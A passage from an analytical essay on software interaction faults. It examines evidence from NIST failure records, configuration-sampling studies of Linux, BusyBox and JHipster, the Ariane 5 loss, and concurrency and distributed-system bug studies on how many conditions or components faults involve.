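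For Linux, one-disabled testing could need up to 16,490 configurations, whereas 18 would be enough to cover every pair if all the features were independent switches. (With *N* tests one can cover all pairs of up to C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) switches, which is 24,310 when *N* is 18.) But many Linux features require or exclude others, and the hard part is finding configurations that obey all these rules. One-disabled testing is appealing because it makes this much easier. For each feature, the tester only has to find a valid configuration that leaves it out and keeps nearly everything else.

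### Ten sampling methods on the same faults

In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016) compared one-disabled testing with nine alternatives on 135 known faults from 24 open-source C programs. Their collection is larger than that of Abal and colleagues, whose earlier Linux study supplied 30 of the faults. They counted a fault as detected if the sample included at least one configuration where it was present, and assumed, without running any tests, that a suitable test would then reveal it.

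To begin with, they made things easy for every method. They sampled each source file separately and ignored the rules about which options can go together. These were the results:

| Method | Configurations in the sample | Faults detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | enough to include each optional piece of code once | 67 |
| Most-enabled-disabled | everything on, then everything off | 78–80 |
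| One-enabled | one option on at a time | 78–80 |
| One-disabled | one option off at a time | 78–80 |
| Random | up to 40 random choices per file | 92 |
| Pairs | every pair of settings | over 92 |
| Five-way and six-way | every combination of five or six settings | 100 |

One-disabled testing caught only 80 percent of the faults here, noticeably fewer than the 96 percent that Abal and colleagues report. At least 13 of these 135 faults need two or more options turned off, compared with four of the 98 in the other collection. The difference between two partly overlapping collections shows how much these figures depend on who collected the bugs.

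Testing every pair of options caught more faults than the number of options each fault needs would suggest. In the presence conditions listed by Medeiros and colleagues, 75 faults need one option, 38 need two, 12 need three and 10 need four or more. Tests of every pair are certain to include the 113 faults that need one or two options, which are 84 percent of the total. They also caught at least 12 of the other 22 by chance.

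Medeiros and colleagues judged most-enabled-disabled sampling the most efficient, since it needs at most two configurations per file and finds nearly four in five faults. Six-way coverage found all 135 faults but took more than 500,000 configurations across all the projects. Combining pairwise with one-disabled testing found 131 of the faults with an average of 3.5 configurations per file, against 10 for six-way coverage, so someone who wants to find most faults quickly has little reason to go beyond that combination.

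One of the faults needs seven options, all of them off. That is one more than in any failure NIST has recorded, so this fault, which comes from a real program, is an exception to the limit of six. A tester who builds the program with everything off will trigger it on the first try, and five-way coverage also found it. A single careless line could cause a fault like this. Suppose a program declares a variable if any of seven options is on, but uses the variable in every configuration. The build fails only when all seven are off. A fault with high interaction strength is rare among random configurations, but it can still be easy to find by testing the extremes.

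### What happens under realistic conditions

Medeiros and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 47 faults from Linux and BusyBox, dropping their simplifying assumptions one by one. The table shows how many of the 47 faults each method detected. A dash means they could not produce the sample.

| Method | Obeying rules between options | Sampling the whole system at once | Including header files | Including the build system |
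|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-enabled-disabled | 23 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| One-disabled | 38 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Random | 39 | 29 | 40 | 41 |
| Pairs | 33 | – | 39 | 33 |
| Three-way | – | – | 43 | 42 |
| Six-way | – | – | – | 47 |

Linux has 293,826 rules about which options can go together. When Medeiros and colleagues tried to cover every three-way combination while obeying these rules, their computer ran out of memory with 120 gigabytes available. A developer of another tool estimated that the job could take months. Even covering pairs became unreliable, because the tool generating the tests used shortcuts that left out some valid pairs. The number of faults detected fell from 39 to 33, and the missed faults included some that pairwise tests should be certain to catch.

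No version of *t*-way coverage worked when sampling the whole system at once, which is necessary to find faults that span several files. One-disabled testing still worked, though it needed almost 8,000 configurations. Including header files, which hold code that many other files share, also greatly increased the number of options to cover. An average Linux source file contains three options of its own, and its header files add another 238.

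So the argument for simple rules rests partly on necessity. Medeiros and colleagues recommend *t*-way coverage with a high *t* for rigorous testing when conditions are favourable, but most-enabled-disabled and similar methods under realistic conditions, because many of the others fail there. Computing has improved since 2016, so exactly where each method fails will have moved, but the number of combinations still grows in the same way.

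Accounting for the build system, which decides which files to compile, also changed the counts. Many Linux files are compiled only if certain options are on. When Medeiros and colleagues added those options to the presence conditions, the share of the same faults that needed only one option fell from 40 percent to 17 percent. A low count can therefore mean that a researcher left out some of the necessary conditions.

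### A system small enough to test completely

All of these collections contain only faults that somebody had already found. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, avoided this problem by testing all 26,257 valid configurations of JHipster 3.6.1, a popular tool that generates the starting code for a web application from the user's choices, such as database and login method. Preparing the tests took eight person-months, and running them took four nights on 80 computers.

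In JHipster, 35.7 percent of the configurations failed to compile, build or run. Six feature interactions accounted for most of these failures, and none involved more than four features. This is the best evidence in the section that interactions involve few features, because testing every configuration would have exposed any larger interaction that stopped the application from building or starting. But JHipster is only one system, and it is small compared with Linux.

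Smaller samples did less well. JHipster's developers routinely tested 12 configurations, which revealed none of the six faults, and the community took several weeks to find and fix them all. One-disabled samples of 34 configurations found only 2.4 of the six faults on average, while testing all 922 valid configurations that fit the one-disabled description found five. The one-disabled rule suits JHipster poorly because many of its options are alternatives. A user can choose an SQL database or MongoDB but not both, so there is no configuration with every option on to start from, and the number of faults found depends heavily on which alternatives the tester happens to pick.

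Halin and colleagues found that covering pairs worked better than the developers' 12 configurations, but warned that it could exceed the project's testing budget. When a third of all configurations fail, a random sample of ten will almost certainly include a failure, but it may well hit the same common fault repeatedly and miss a rarer one.

Two of the JHipster faults that Böhm and colleagues list could be mistaken for one. The first occurs with "(Microservice or Gateway) and UAA and Docker", and the second with "(Microservice or Gateway) and UAA and not Docker". UAA is a way of handling logins. Each formula names four features, but three settings are enough to trigger the fault. Docker is always either on or off, so every microservice or gateway that uses UAA has one of the two faults. A tester who saw only which configurations failed would conclude that there was a single fault with a strength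 of 2.

### Many apparent interactions have a simpler cause

A bug that shows up only in certain configurations need not be caused by features interacting. In *Feature Interaction Faults Revisited*, Garvin and Cohen (2011) defined interaction faults in terms of the code and applied the definition to hundreds of reported faults in the compiler GCC and the web browser Firefox. Only 28 looked like interaction faults, and only three of those met the definition.

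Tests could have exposed the other 25 faults without deliberately combining features. Changing the configuration only made these faults easier to trigger. Garvin and Cohen count this as a benefit of interaction testing, and for a tester it is. However, most of the faults in this study were therefore not composition faults, and the three that were are too few to support any conclusion about the distribution of component counts.

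The way Nguyen and colleagues' tool works suggests why the true interactions so often involve two features. It looks for variables and functions that two features share. One feature might declare a variable that another uses, or release memory that another is still reading. The researchers list nine such combinations of operations, each involving two pieces of code. In one Linux driver, for example, one piece sets a pointer and another follows it. If a user leaves out the first piece and keeps the second, the program crashes.

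A fault can still involve more than two options, because one piece of code may depend on several. The line that sets the pointer, for instance, is present only when two options are both on. The tool searches only for pairs of operations, so it could not measure how often a fault requires three pieces of code together.

### Slowdowns follow a different pattern

Features can also affect each other's speed. Suppose a database takes 100 seconds to do a job, encryption adds 50 seconds and compression adds 20. Using both would take 170 seconds if neither affected the other. But compressed data is smaller and so quicker to encrypt, and the job might take only 140. Researchers call the 30-second difference a performance interaction. Such an interaction is a failure only if it breaks a limit set in a specification, so performance interactions don't belong in the same count as crashes.

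Apel and colleagues looked at several kinds of interaction in 2013. For performance they used measurements that Siegmund and colleagues had made of Apache with nine optional plugins, and counted every group of plugins whose combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. For comparison they counted configuration faults in GCC, paths of execution in BusyBox that need several features, and pieces of Linux code that several options control. (They use the word *order* for the number of features minus one, so a pair has order one.)

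All four systems had interactions among three or more features. The largest, in Linux, had order 33, meaning that 34 options controlled the same piece of code. Like the avionics branch with 19 variables, it shows where a high-strength fault could occur, not that one was found. Interactions that a user could observe, such as faults and slowdowns, seldom reached high orders. Apel and colleagues still thought their preliminary results counted against the usual assumption that most interactions involve only pairs.

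They also warned against studying only mature software, because its developers may already have removed many of the interactions. Siegmund and colleagues found that when a large group of features interacts to affect performance, smaller groups within it often do too, so measuring pairs can at least show where to look for larger interactions.

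## The case that counts of past failures cannot support a guarantee

A sceptic can accept every count in NIST's records and still reject a guarantee based on them, because the records describe only faults that somebody found. A guarantee also has to cover the faults that nobody has found, and those may well need more conditions. The NIST researchers Kuhn and Reilly conceded that covering all combinations up to some strength is clearly not exhaustive, because the errors that remain might need one more condition. On a page listing its data sources, NIST calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" and asks readers to contribute more.

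Some testers doubted combinatorial testing from early on. In 2003 James Bach and Pat Schroeder published a critique of pairwise testing, which by Bach's count was already the subject of more than 40 articles and conference papers. O'Reilly's *A Closer Look at All Pairs Testing*, a textbook chapter that cites them, remarks that it is tempting to say people have written more about the technique than they know about it. On DevelopSense, a website about software testing, one tester called the critique an "earthquake". This tester had once spent time planning tests for a product when, in hindsight, running it and watching what it did would have been better. The product came out four months late, and the company then withdrew it for about six months. One anecdote doesn't settle much, but it illustrates that arranging combinations can take time away from finding out which conditions matter, which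 the failure counts don't measure.

### How a fault gets into the record

A fault enters a failure record only if someone triggers it, reports it and works out what caused it. Faults that need many conditions are less likely to pass each of these steps.

Suppose every factor has four values and users choose among them at random. A fault that needs two particular settings appears about once in 16 runs, and one that needs seven appears about once in 16,384. After 1,000 runs, users have met the first fault about 60 times, but there is a 6 percent chance that anyone has met the second. *Estimating software reliability using size-biased modelling* starts from the same idea, that users are unlikely to encounter a bug on a path their inputs rarely follow. It also notes that nobody had systematically studied how a bug's properties affect its chance of detection, so the size of the effect is uncertain.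 Real users and testers also don't choose settings at random. In their 2019 slides, Kuhn and colleagues note that a network is unlikely to end up by accident in a configuration that locks it up, but that an attacker looking for one is much more likely to find it.

The number of reports of a failure depends on how many people can encounter it. According to *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (2011), a study of Debian Linux packages, the number of installations limits how many defects users report for a package. The effect should be much stronger for combinations of packages. If each package is on one machine in ten, independently of the others, a clash between two of them can affect 10,000 machines out of a million. A clash among six can affect only one machine, and its owner may restart it without reporting the failure.

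The need to diagnose a bug also limits which failures get counted. Product-line researchers often find bugs by searching for the code changes that fixed them. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) cites a finding by Bird and colleagues that reports of more severe bugs are less likely to be linked to the source code. This shows that the bugs researchers can trace are not a random sample of the bugs people report. It doesn't show that complex faults are left out, because severity is different from interaction strength.

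### The recalls that nobody could classify

Wallace and Kuhn could count the conditions for only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls they examined, which leaves 233, or 68 percent, without a count. In the 109 classified cases, 97 percent of failures needed at most two conditions. If all 233 of the others needed more than two, the figure for all 342 would be 31 percent. If none did, it would be 99 percent. We can't narrow that range without assuming that the unclassified recalls resemble the classified ones.

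Many of the gaps have an innocent explanation. Kuhn and Reilly observed that the medical reports were much less complete than those from the browser and server developers, and a manufacturer can describe a simple fault briefly. But one detailed study suggests that the missing cases may be the harder ones. In *Reproducibility of environment-dependent software failures*, Cavezza, Pietrantuono and colleagues started with 568 closed failure reports for version 5.1 of the MySQL database and identified 82 failures that depended on the state of the environment, such as how busy the disk was. They wanted to reproduce these, but had to discard 20 because the report gave no workload to trigger the failure, or only an ambiguous one. They explain that such failures are hard to reproduce, so the people reporting them often can't say how to do it. After other exclusions, for example because a version of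 MySQL was no longer available, only seven of the 82 were left.

Researchers who count conditions apply similar filters. Fögen and Lichter examined 434 failures in a new life insurance system and counted conditions for 212, none of which needed more than four. They excluded eight reports that were too vague, 38 failures that depended on timing or the order of events, and 176 failures in passing data between systems, which any input would trigger. Including the 176 would have made the typical failure look even simpler, while including the 38 could have made it look more complicated. They acknowledge that the full set of failures is unknown, and that a developer who finds a fault may fix it without filing a report.

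### Counting too many conditions, or too few

Even a detailed report can lead to a wrong count. Kuhn and Reilly may have counted irrelevant settings in some Apache reports, but that would make the recorded strengths too high, so it isn't evidence against the limit of six.

Undercounting is a more serious problem for the limit. Mozilla's reports often named the function that triggered a bug, and Kuhn and Reilly counted calling that function as one condition. They warned that the function might itself set several conditions that were the real cause, which would make the recorded number too low. Some Apache reports listed only viewing a particular web page as the cause of the failure. The page counts as one condition, but a tester might have to get many details right to build another page that causes the same failure.

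Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. They might roughly cancel in a claim about the average failure, but they can't in a claim about the maximum, because a single undercounted failure can disprove it, however many other counts are inflated.

### What 803 reports can rule out

Suppose, for now, that every count is correct and that the reports are a random sample of all failures. Let *p* be the proportion of failures that need seven or more conditions. The chance that *n* reports include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing none is the 95 percent upper bound:

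*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The four original NIST samples contain at most 109 + 194 + 171 + 329 = 803 reports, which gives an upper bound of 0.37 percent. The real number of reports is lower, because Kuhn and Reilly's percentages don't fit their full samples. For Mozilla, an entry of 0.6 percent and two of 2.2 percent are possible only if the total was between 178 and 181 reports, not 194. The Apache percentages fit a total of 168 or 84, but not 171. Kuhn and Reilly presumably couldn't classify the missing reports. That leaves between 700 and 787 reports, depending mostly on which Apache total is right.

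A bound of 0.4 percent would satisfy most testers. It is less reassuring for a system with many undiscovered faults. The table shows how many of 5,000 such faults could need seven or more conditions without contradicting the record:

| Reports with no such failure | Upper bound on their share (%) | Possible number among 5,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.43 | 21 |
| 803 | 0.37 | 19 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 | 5 |
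| 292,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The true share could be zero, because these figures are only upper bounds. (For configuration faults it isn't quite zero, because Medeiros and colleagues found one that occurs only with seven options turned off.) But using failure counts to show that a system with 5,000 faults probably has none above strength six would require something like the last row's sample of about 292,000 reports. With that many, the bound is low enough to give a 95 percent chance that none of the 5,000 faults is that strong.

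NIST now has more data than it did in 2004. On its *Our Research Program* page, NIST applies the limit of six to "thousands of failure reports", which would lower the bound to around 0.1 percent or below. However, the largest sample NIST has described is more than 3,000 denial-of-service flaws, which are weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

The bound depends even more on the assumption that the recorded failures are a random sample. In the earlier example of users who choose among four values at random, a seven-condition fault has a 6 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 runs. If the record includes every fault that needs fewer conditions but only 6 percent of the seven-condition ones, then an upper bound of 0.37 percent on the recorded failures allows almost 6 percent of the faults in the software to need seven conditions, or nearly 300 out of 5,000. The example is crude, since good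 testers deliberately look for odd cases and some of the simpler faults would escape too. Still, a fairly ordinary amount of selection can weaken the bound by a factor of sixteen, and collecting more reports of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

The 803 reports are also not independent observations. Apart from the medical recalls, they come from three systems, and faults in the same system share its design, programmers and testers. For someone facing a new system, it might be fairer to treat each data set as one observation. NIST has ten data sets, and none contains a failure of strength seven or more. With *n* = 10, the same formula gives an upper bound of 26 percent on the share of comparable data sets that include such a failure.

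In *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that how well a set of tests works depends on what share of faults need one condition, two conditions and so on, and that this distribution "is not known". They suggest that testers assume a distribution based on experience, for example that 60 percent of faults need one condition, 25 percent two, 10 percent three and 5 percent four. These figures total 100 percent, which leaves no room for faults that need five or more. That is reasonable for planning a test budget, but a safety argument that used the figures would be assuming that no such faults exist, which it has to prove.

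### Finished products and hard-to-reproduce bugs

NIST's main reply is that if easy faults disappear first, finished products should fail in more complicated ways than software in development, but the recalled medical devices failed under fewer conditions than the unfinished browser and server. In their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues also cite a study by Pan of operating system functions in 15 commercial products, in which trying single values triggered more than 80 percent of the errors detected.

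This is good evidence that many simple faults survive release, not only exotic ones. But the comparison mixes up maturity with size, because the medical programs had roughly 10,000 to 100,000 lines of code and were probably simpler than the browser and server from the start. The reply also doesn't address the selection problem, since somebody had to trigger, report and diagnose the failures of finished products too.

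A second reply concerns Mandelbugs, which are hard to reproduce. According to Cavezza and colleagues, a bug can be a Mandelbug because of a delay between the fault and the visible failure, interactions with hardware or other programs, the timing of inputs, or the order of operations. Some Mandelbugs, known as *Heisenbugs*, change their behaviour when a developer tries to observe them. Cavezza and colleagues cite an analysis of flight software from 18 NASA space missions in which 36.5 percent of the bugs were Mandelbugs.

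In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, Ratliff and colleagues found a higher interaction strength for Mandelbugs than for simple bugs, but the numbers were still small. In the study's 242 MySQL bug reports, according to Fögen and Lichter, about 49 percent of the failures needed one condition, 86 percent at most two and 97 percent at most three, and none needed more than five. The average works out at about 1.7 conditions. The case for covering small combinations would be seriously weakened if Mandelbugs typically needed ten or twenty.

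Fögen and Lichter also give figures from Cotroneo and colleagues, who studied MySQL and Apache and found far more complicated failures. Only 9 percent needed a single condition, 53 percent needed three or more, and the average was about 2.7. In the other MySQL study, only 14 percent needed three or more. The gap may come partly from including Apache and partly from choosing different bugs or defining a condition differently. Yet the maximum was five in both studies. A sceptic can fairly say that the averages depend on who counts the conditions, but the maximum is harder to dismiss because it has held up across teams and methods, at least for failures that someone managed to diagnose.

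The counts also leave out environmental conditions, which can affect whether a failure occurs. Cavezza and colleagues ran the workload for each of their seven MySQL failures ten times in each of eight environments, which combined high or low levels of database memory use, disk use and number of connected users. The same workload could fail on one run and succeed on the next. Heavy disk use and many simultaneous users made the failures more likely to recur.

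The definition of interaction strength works best when the right settings trigger the failure every time. If they trigger it in only three runs out of ten, a tester who tries them once will probably miss it. Any count that left out disk use and the number of users may also be too low. A failure recorded as needing two conditions might in practice have needed four before anyone had a realistic chance of seeing it. Four is still within NIST's range, so the Mandelbug evidence mostly supports the limit, provided testers know which parts of the environment to vary.

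### Faults that nobody had to report

One way around the selection problem is to plant faults and see which ones the tests catch. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) did this with train control software. Tests of every pair caught 52 percent of the planted faults on average, tests of every 3-way combination caught 57 percent, and tests of every 4-way combination 60 percent. This surprised the researchers, who had expected better results based on studies of real faults. They suggested that faults might involve more factors than people had thought.

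That is possible, but the figures are at least as much evidence that the tests were missing something. Moving from pairs to 4-way combinations raised detection by only eight percentage points, and even the 4-way tests ran just 88 percent of the code, so they couldn't catch faults in the rest. Control software also responds to timing and to earlier events, and the researchers thought that adding timing information might make the tests more effective. If so, a 7-way covering array over the same inputs might not have helped much. Planted faults can also differ from the mistakes programmers make. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the promise that 4-way tests are enough for this kind of software than against the limit of six.

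The other way to answer the selection objection is to test every configuration, as Halin and colleagues did with JHipster. The faults they found involved at most four features, and finding them didn't depend on anyone happening to encounter a fault and choosing to report it. The result therefore answers the objection, at least for small systems and for the kinds of failure the tests could recognise.

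## Whether the conditions counted are components

The limit of six in NIST's records applies to factor settings. A fault can involve fewer components than settings, as in the pressure and volume program, or more. In BusyBox, Abal and colleagues found a fault that needs one setting but involves two subsystems. Some networking code passes the wrong format to a printing function whenever large-file support is on, and that option belongs to a separate group of utilities.

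Testers count settings because they can change them, but someone assembling a system from a library needs to know how many components to check together. Several research groups have counted machines, threads or large components directly, which comes closer to answering that question. However, their definitions of an "involved" part vary enough to change the answer.

### Five ways to count Ariane 5

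Kuhn and colleagues counted the first Ariane 5 rocket's high horizontal velocity as the only condition for its loss in 1996, although they recognised that the software error was a failed numerical conversion.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, describes how that velocity led to the explosion. The rocket had two inertial reference systems, one active and one backup, to measure its orientation and movement. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, which proved useful once, in 1989. Running the alignment software after lift-off served no purpose on Ariane 5, but engineers kept this feature so that the two rockets would have software in common.

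Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a value that the alignment software derived from this velocity exceeded 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit integer meant to hold it. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that those values could not get too large.

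The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The engineers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

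The Board did not count the parts involved, but its account supports at least five different totals:

| Question | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Which operating conditions triggered the failure in the rocket as built? | 1 | high horizontal velocity |
| Which separately developed parts had to come together for the number to overflow? | 2 | the Ariane 4 inertial unit and the Ariane 5 trajectory |
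| Which design decisions did the loss depend on? | 4 | alignment after lift-off, the unprotected conversion, shutdown after an error, the same software in both units |
| Which equipment failed or acted on bad data? | 6 | two inertial units, the main computer, three engine nozzles |
| How many parts did engineers have to change to prevent it? | 1 | the inertial unit |

The main computer's mistake is not among the four decisions, because the Board considered the loss inevitable once both units had stopped. If a tester had been able to reverse each of the four decisions, they would have been factors too, and this longer list would have raised the interaction strength from 1 to 5 without any change to the rocket.

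For composition, the most relevant count is two: the inertial unit and the new trajectory. The unit worked on Ariane 4 but failed when engineers combined it with the Ariane 5 trajectory. According to the Board, a ground test that fed the unit simulated signals for that trajectory would have exposed the problem. Nobody ran such a test because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The full-system simulations also missed the problem because they used software models in place of the real units, partly on the grounds that the units were already fully qualified. The Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that a critical unit was valid because it had passed its own tests or flown on Ariane 4.

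The Ariane 5 failure was a composition fault with a low component count, but a team testing pairs of components could still have missed it, because one of the pair was a trajectory, which few people would list as a component.

Studies of larger numbers of failures mostly count the parts needed to trigger a failure, the parts at fault, or the parts developers changed to fix it. For Ariane 5, these counts would be two, one and one respectively, if the inertial unit was at fault.

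### Parts needed to trigger a failure

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many machines, including the Cassandra database and the Hadoop file system. They sampled at random from serious failures that developers had confirmed, and reproduced 73 of the 198. For each failure they worked out the fewest machines, or *nodes*, and the fewest input events that could trigger it. An event might be writing to a file, changing the configuration or losing contact with a machine.

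| Number needed | Failures needing this many nodes (%) | Failures needing this many events (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 23 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 or more | 2 | 10 |

These systems typically run on very large clusters, yet 98 percent of the failures needed no more than three nodes. The result was the same for the 48 catastrophic failures, which cut off all or most users or lost most of their data.

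In one Hadoop failure, a user uploads a block of data while only one storage machine is running. The coordinating machine queues the block for copying as version 100. The user then adds to the block, and the storage machine relabels it version 101, but the queue entry stays at 100. When a second storage machine starts, the coordinating machine sends the first a request to copy version 100 to the new one. The first machine no longer has that version and rejects the request, so the block never gets its second copy, and a single disk failure could destroy it.

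This failure needs three events and three nodes, but the mistake is one stale number in one queue. The two storage machines run the same program, so the three nodes run only two different programs, both from the same project. Node counts are therefore good evidence that engineers can reproduce failures on a small cluster, which was what Yuan and colleagues wanted to know, but weaker evidence about composing parts that different teams built.

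The event counts also leave out the order of events and the specific requirements they had to meet. In 88 percent of the failures that needed more than one event, or about two thirds of all the failures, the events had to happen in a particular order. Many events also had to meet specific requirements, such as a write to one particular block. A failure that needs three events could easily need more than three conditions as NIST counts them.

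Researchers have also counted threads. A *thread* is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program, and a *concurrency bug* appears only when the steps of different threads interleave in certain orders. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 such bugs in MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. Of these, 101 required no more than two threads, even though the servers can run hundreds at once. Lu and colleagues explain that most threads don't interact closely with many others. Heavy load makes these bugs more likely to appear, but only because it gives the same two threads more chances to interleave in an order that triggers the bug.

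They also counted the variables and memory accesses involved. Of the 74 bugs that were not deadlocks, 25 involved more than one variable. In one Mozilla bug, three variables described a piece of text: the characters, where the useful part started and how long it was. If one thread drew the text while another was still updating them, the program could crash. That bug involves two threads and three variables, and a tester who controlled the order of accesses to only one of the variables could not be sure of triggering it.

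One of the deadlocks, also in Mozilla, needed three threads. Suppose thread A holds lock 1 and waits for lock 2, B holds lock 2 and waits for lock 3, and C holds lock 3 and waits for lock 1. None of them can continue. If we remove any one thread, the other two can finish, because one of them gets the lock it needs and then releases the lock the other is waiting for. This was the only deadlock of its kind among the 31, so such cases seem to be rare, but testing every pair of threads would miss them.

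The result for pairs of threads has held up well. In *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 200 bugs that developers fixed between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 197 (98.5 percent) needed at most two threads, compared with 96 percent in 2008 for a very different kind of program.

The kernel study also shows that the number of components depends on what researchers count. Hardware can interrupt the kernel at almost any moment, for example when a network card receives data, and the kernel then runs a short piece of code called an interrupt handler. Of the 200 bugs, 55 caused a failure only when a particular interrupt occurred. When Gong and colleagues counted the threads needed for deadlocks, they did not treat interrupt handlers as separate threads, because a handler runs in the context of the thread it interrupts.

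This is a sensible way to describe the kernel, but it hides some interactions among three parts. In one of their examples, thread A holds a first lock. Thread B, on another processor, holds a second lock and waits for the first. An interrupt then stops thread A, and the interrupt handler tries to take the second lock. The handler can't finish until B releases that lock, B can't continue until A releases the first one, and A can't resume until the handler finishes. The deadlock requires all three parts, but counting threads gives only two.

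Most of the 55 bugs may well need only one thread and one interrupt. But if all of them needed two threads as well as the interrupt, then 58 of the 200 bugs, or 29 percent, would need at least three parts, compared with 1.5 percent when only threads are counted. The hardware could count as a part too. Gong and colleagues found that 90 of the bugs depended on particular devices or processors, and so could not appear in the virtual machines that an automated kernel-testing service uses.

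Both studies of concurrency bugs probably favour well-understood cases. Lu and colleagues started from reports with clear, detailed explanations of the cause. Gong and colleagues searched for keywords, and in a check on 100 random code changes, their search found three of the five that fixed concurrency bugs.

Each of the three studies also includes a failure that needs far more than six parts. Yuan and colleagues found one in which the whole cluster hung, but only with more than 1,024 nodes, when simultaneous connections to the Redis database exceeded an operating system limit. Lu and colleagues describe a version of MySQL that restarted whenever a thread had waited too long for a lock. The developers had underestimated how long the waits could get, so the server kept crashing for users running 2,048 worker threads. In the Linux study, a change that sped up memory management for 2 to 20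 threads caused severe slowdowns with hundreds.

In NIST's terms, the Redis failure has an interaction strength of 1, because a tester only has to set the number of connections above the limit. But the failure needs over a thousand components to occur, and no group of six nodes would show anything wrong. Each study had only one such failure, for a total of three in about 500. A tester who treats load as a factor can find these failures easily, but one who checks small groups of components and never builds the full system could miss them.

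### Parts at fault

Counting the parts at fault is harder than counting the parts needed to trigger a failure, because people have to agree on what each part should have done. This is most obvious when the parts are separately built systems. In *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, a talk for engineers who keep large services running, Xu and Sun (2024) give an example in which Spark, a program for processing large data sets, reads a compressed file and checks its reported size, which is −1. Reporting −1 could be a reasonable way to indicate that the size is unknown, and expecting a size of at least zero is also reasonable, but the two systems don't share a convention. Xu and Sun point out that few interfaces between such systems have a formal description, so there may be no document that settles which side is wrong.

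In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) studied failures of this kind in cloud systems and called for testing systems against each other. Their test of Spark with Hive, a separately developed system for storing and querying data, exposed 15 new discrepancies in how the two handle data. Unlike most of the faults in NIST's records, these are composition faults in the full sense. They are good evidence that checking pairs of mature components is worthwhile, but little evidence of how many components such faults usually need, because a test with only two systems can't reveal a fault that needs three.

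Physical systems raise the same difficulty. Suppose a car's cruise control commands acceleration while its collision avoidance commands braking. Each feature is working as designed, and the fault is the lack of a rule for which one takes priority. Engineers could add such a rule for every pair and still have a problem. If feature A overrides B, B overrides C, and C overrides A, the rules settle every pair but give no answer when all three act at once. The fault is in the set of rules, not in any single rule or feature, and it takes all three features to show it.

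When programmers share a codebase, it is easier to tell which code is wrong, but a bug's causes can still lie in different subsystems. Of the 43 Linux bugs that Abal and colleagues collected, 30 involved at least one feature from a subsystem other than the one where the bug occurred, as did seven of the 18 bugs in BusyBox. Most Linux developers work on a single subsystem, and one of them confirmed to the researchers that features cutting across subsystems are a frequent source of bugs.

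These figures show where the features come from, not how many subsystems contain a mistake. One of the 30 bugs involves two subsystems because a driver misused a file system interface, but only the driver was wrong. Garvin and Cohen's study of apparent interaction faults suggests that the number of parts at fault can be much lower than the number involved. The 30 out of 43 does show that a bug with one or two features in its presence condition can easily cross a boundary between teams, but it isn't an estimate for Linux as a whole.

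The number of parts a fault damages also differs from the number needed to cause it. Fonseca, Li and colleagues (2010), in *A Study of the Internal and External Effects of Concurrency Bugs*, analysed 80 concurrency bugs in MySQL. About 12 silently corrupted the database's internal data, sometimes long before users noticed, and all but one of those 12 corrupted several data structures. Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *CSnake*, look for failures in distributed systems in which a fault spreads from one component to another and keeps reproducing itself. The number of components damaged in such a failure may mostly depend on the system's size and how long it ran, so it is little guide to how many components it took to start the failure.

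### Parts changed in the fix

The units counted in *Exploring the missing link* (Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova, 2012) come closest to components in the sense that matters for a library. The study examined the software of a NASA mission with 21 large components, which teams at two to four locations had built over almost ten years. Together the components had more than 8,000 files and millions of lines of code. The project recorded every change engineers made in response to each failure, so the researchers could see which components each fix touched. The study included problems that engineers caught before release as well as failures in orbit.

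Of 1,257 failures, 82 percent led to changes only in the component that had failed. The other 18 percent led to changes in at least one other component, either along with the failed one (15 percent) or instead of it (3 percent).

Many of these changes were to documents, and in 39 percent of cases engineers changed only the requirements. Document changes don't explain the fixes to multiple components, however. In an earlier study of 404 failures from the same mission, which counted only changes to source code, 12 percent of the fixes still involved at least two components.

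The study is less informative about how many components the larger fixes involved. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova report that the average number of fixed components per failure ranged from 1.00 to 2.77, depending on which component had failed, and that one failure led to fixes in 41 components. These figures are counts of change notices. Each notice covers one component, but a component could receive several notices for the same failure. There were about two notices per failure, and roughly three quarters of notices were for the component that had failed, so that component alone averaged about 1.5 notices per failure. The averages are therefore too high as counts of distinct components, and the 41 may be too. Repeated notices don't inflate the 15 percent figure, but it combines fixes to two components with fixes to many.

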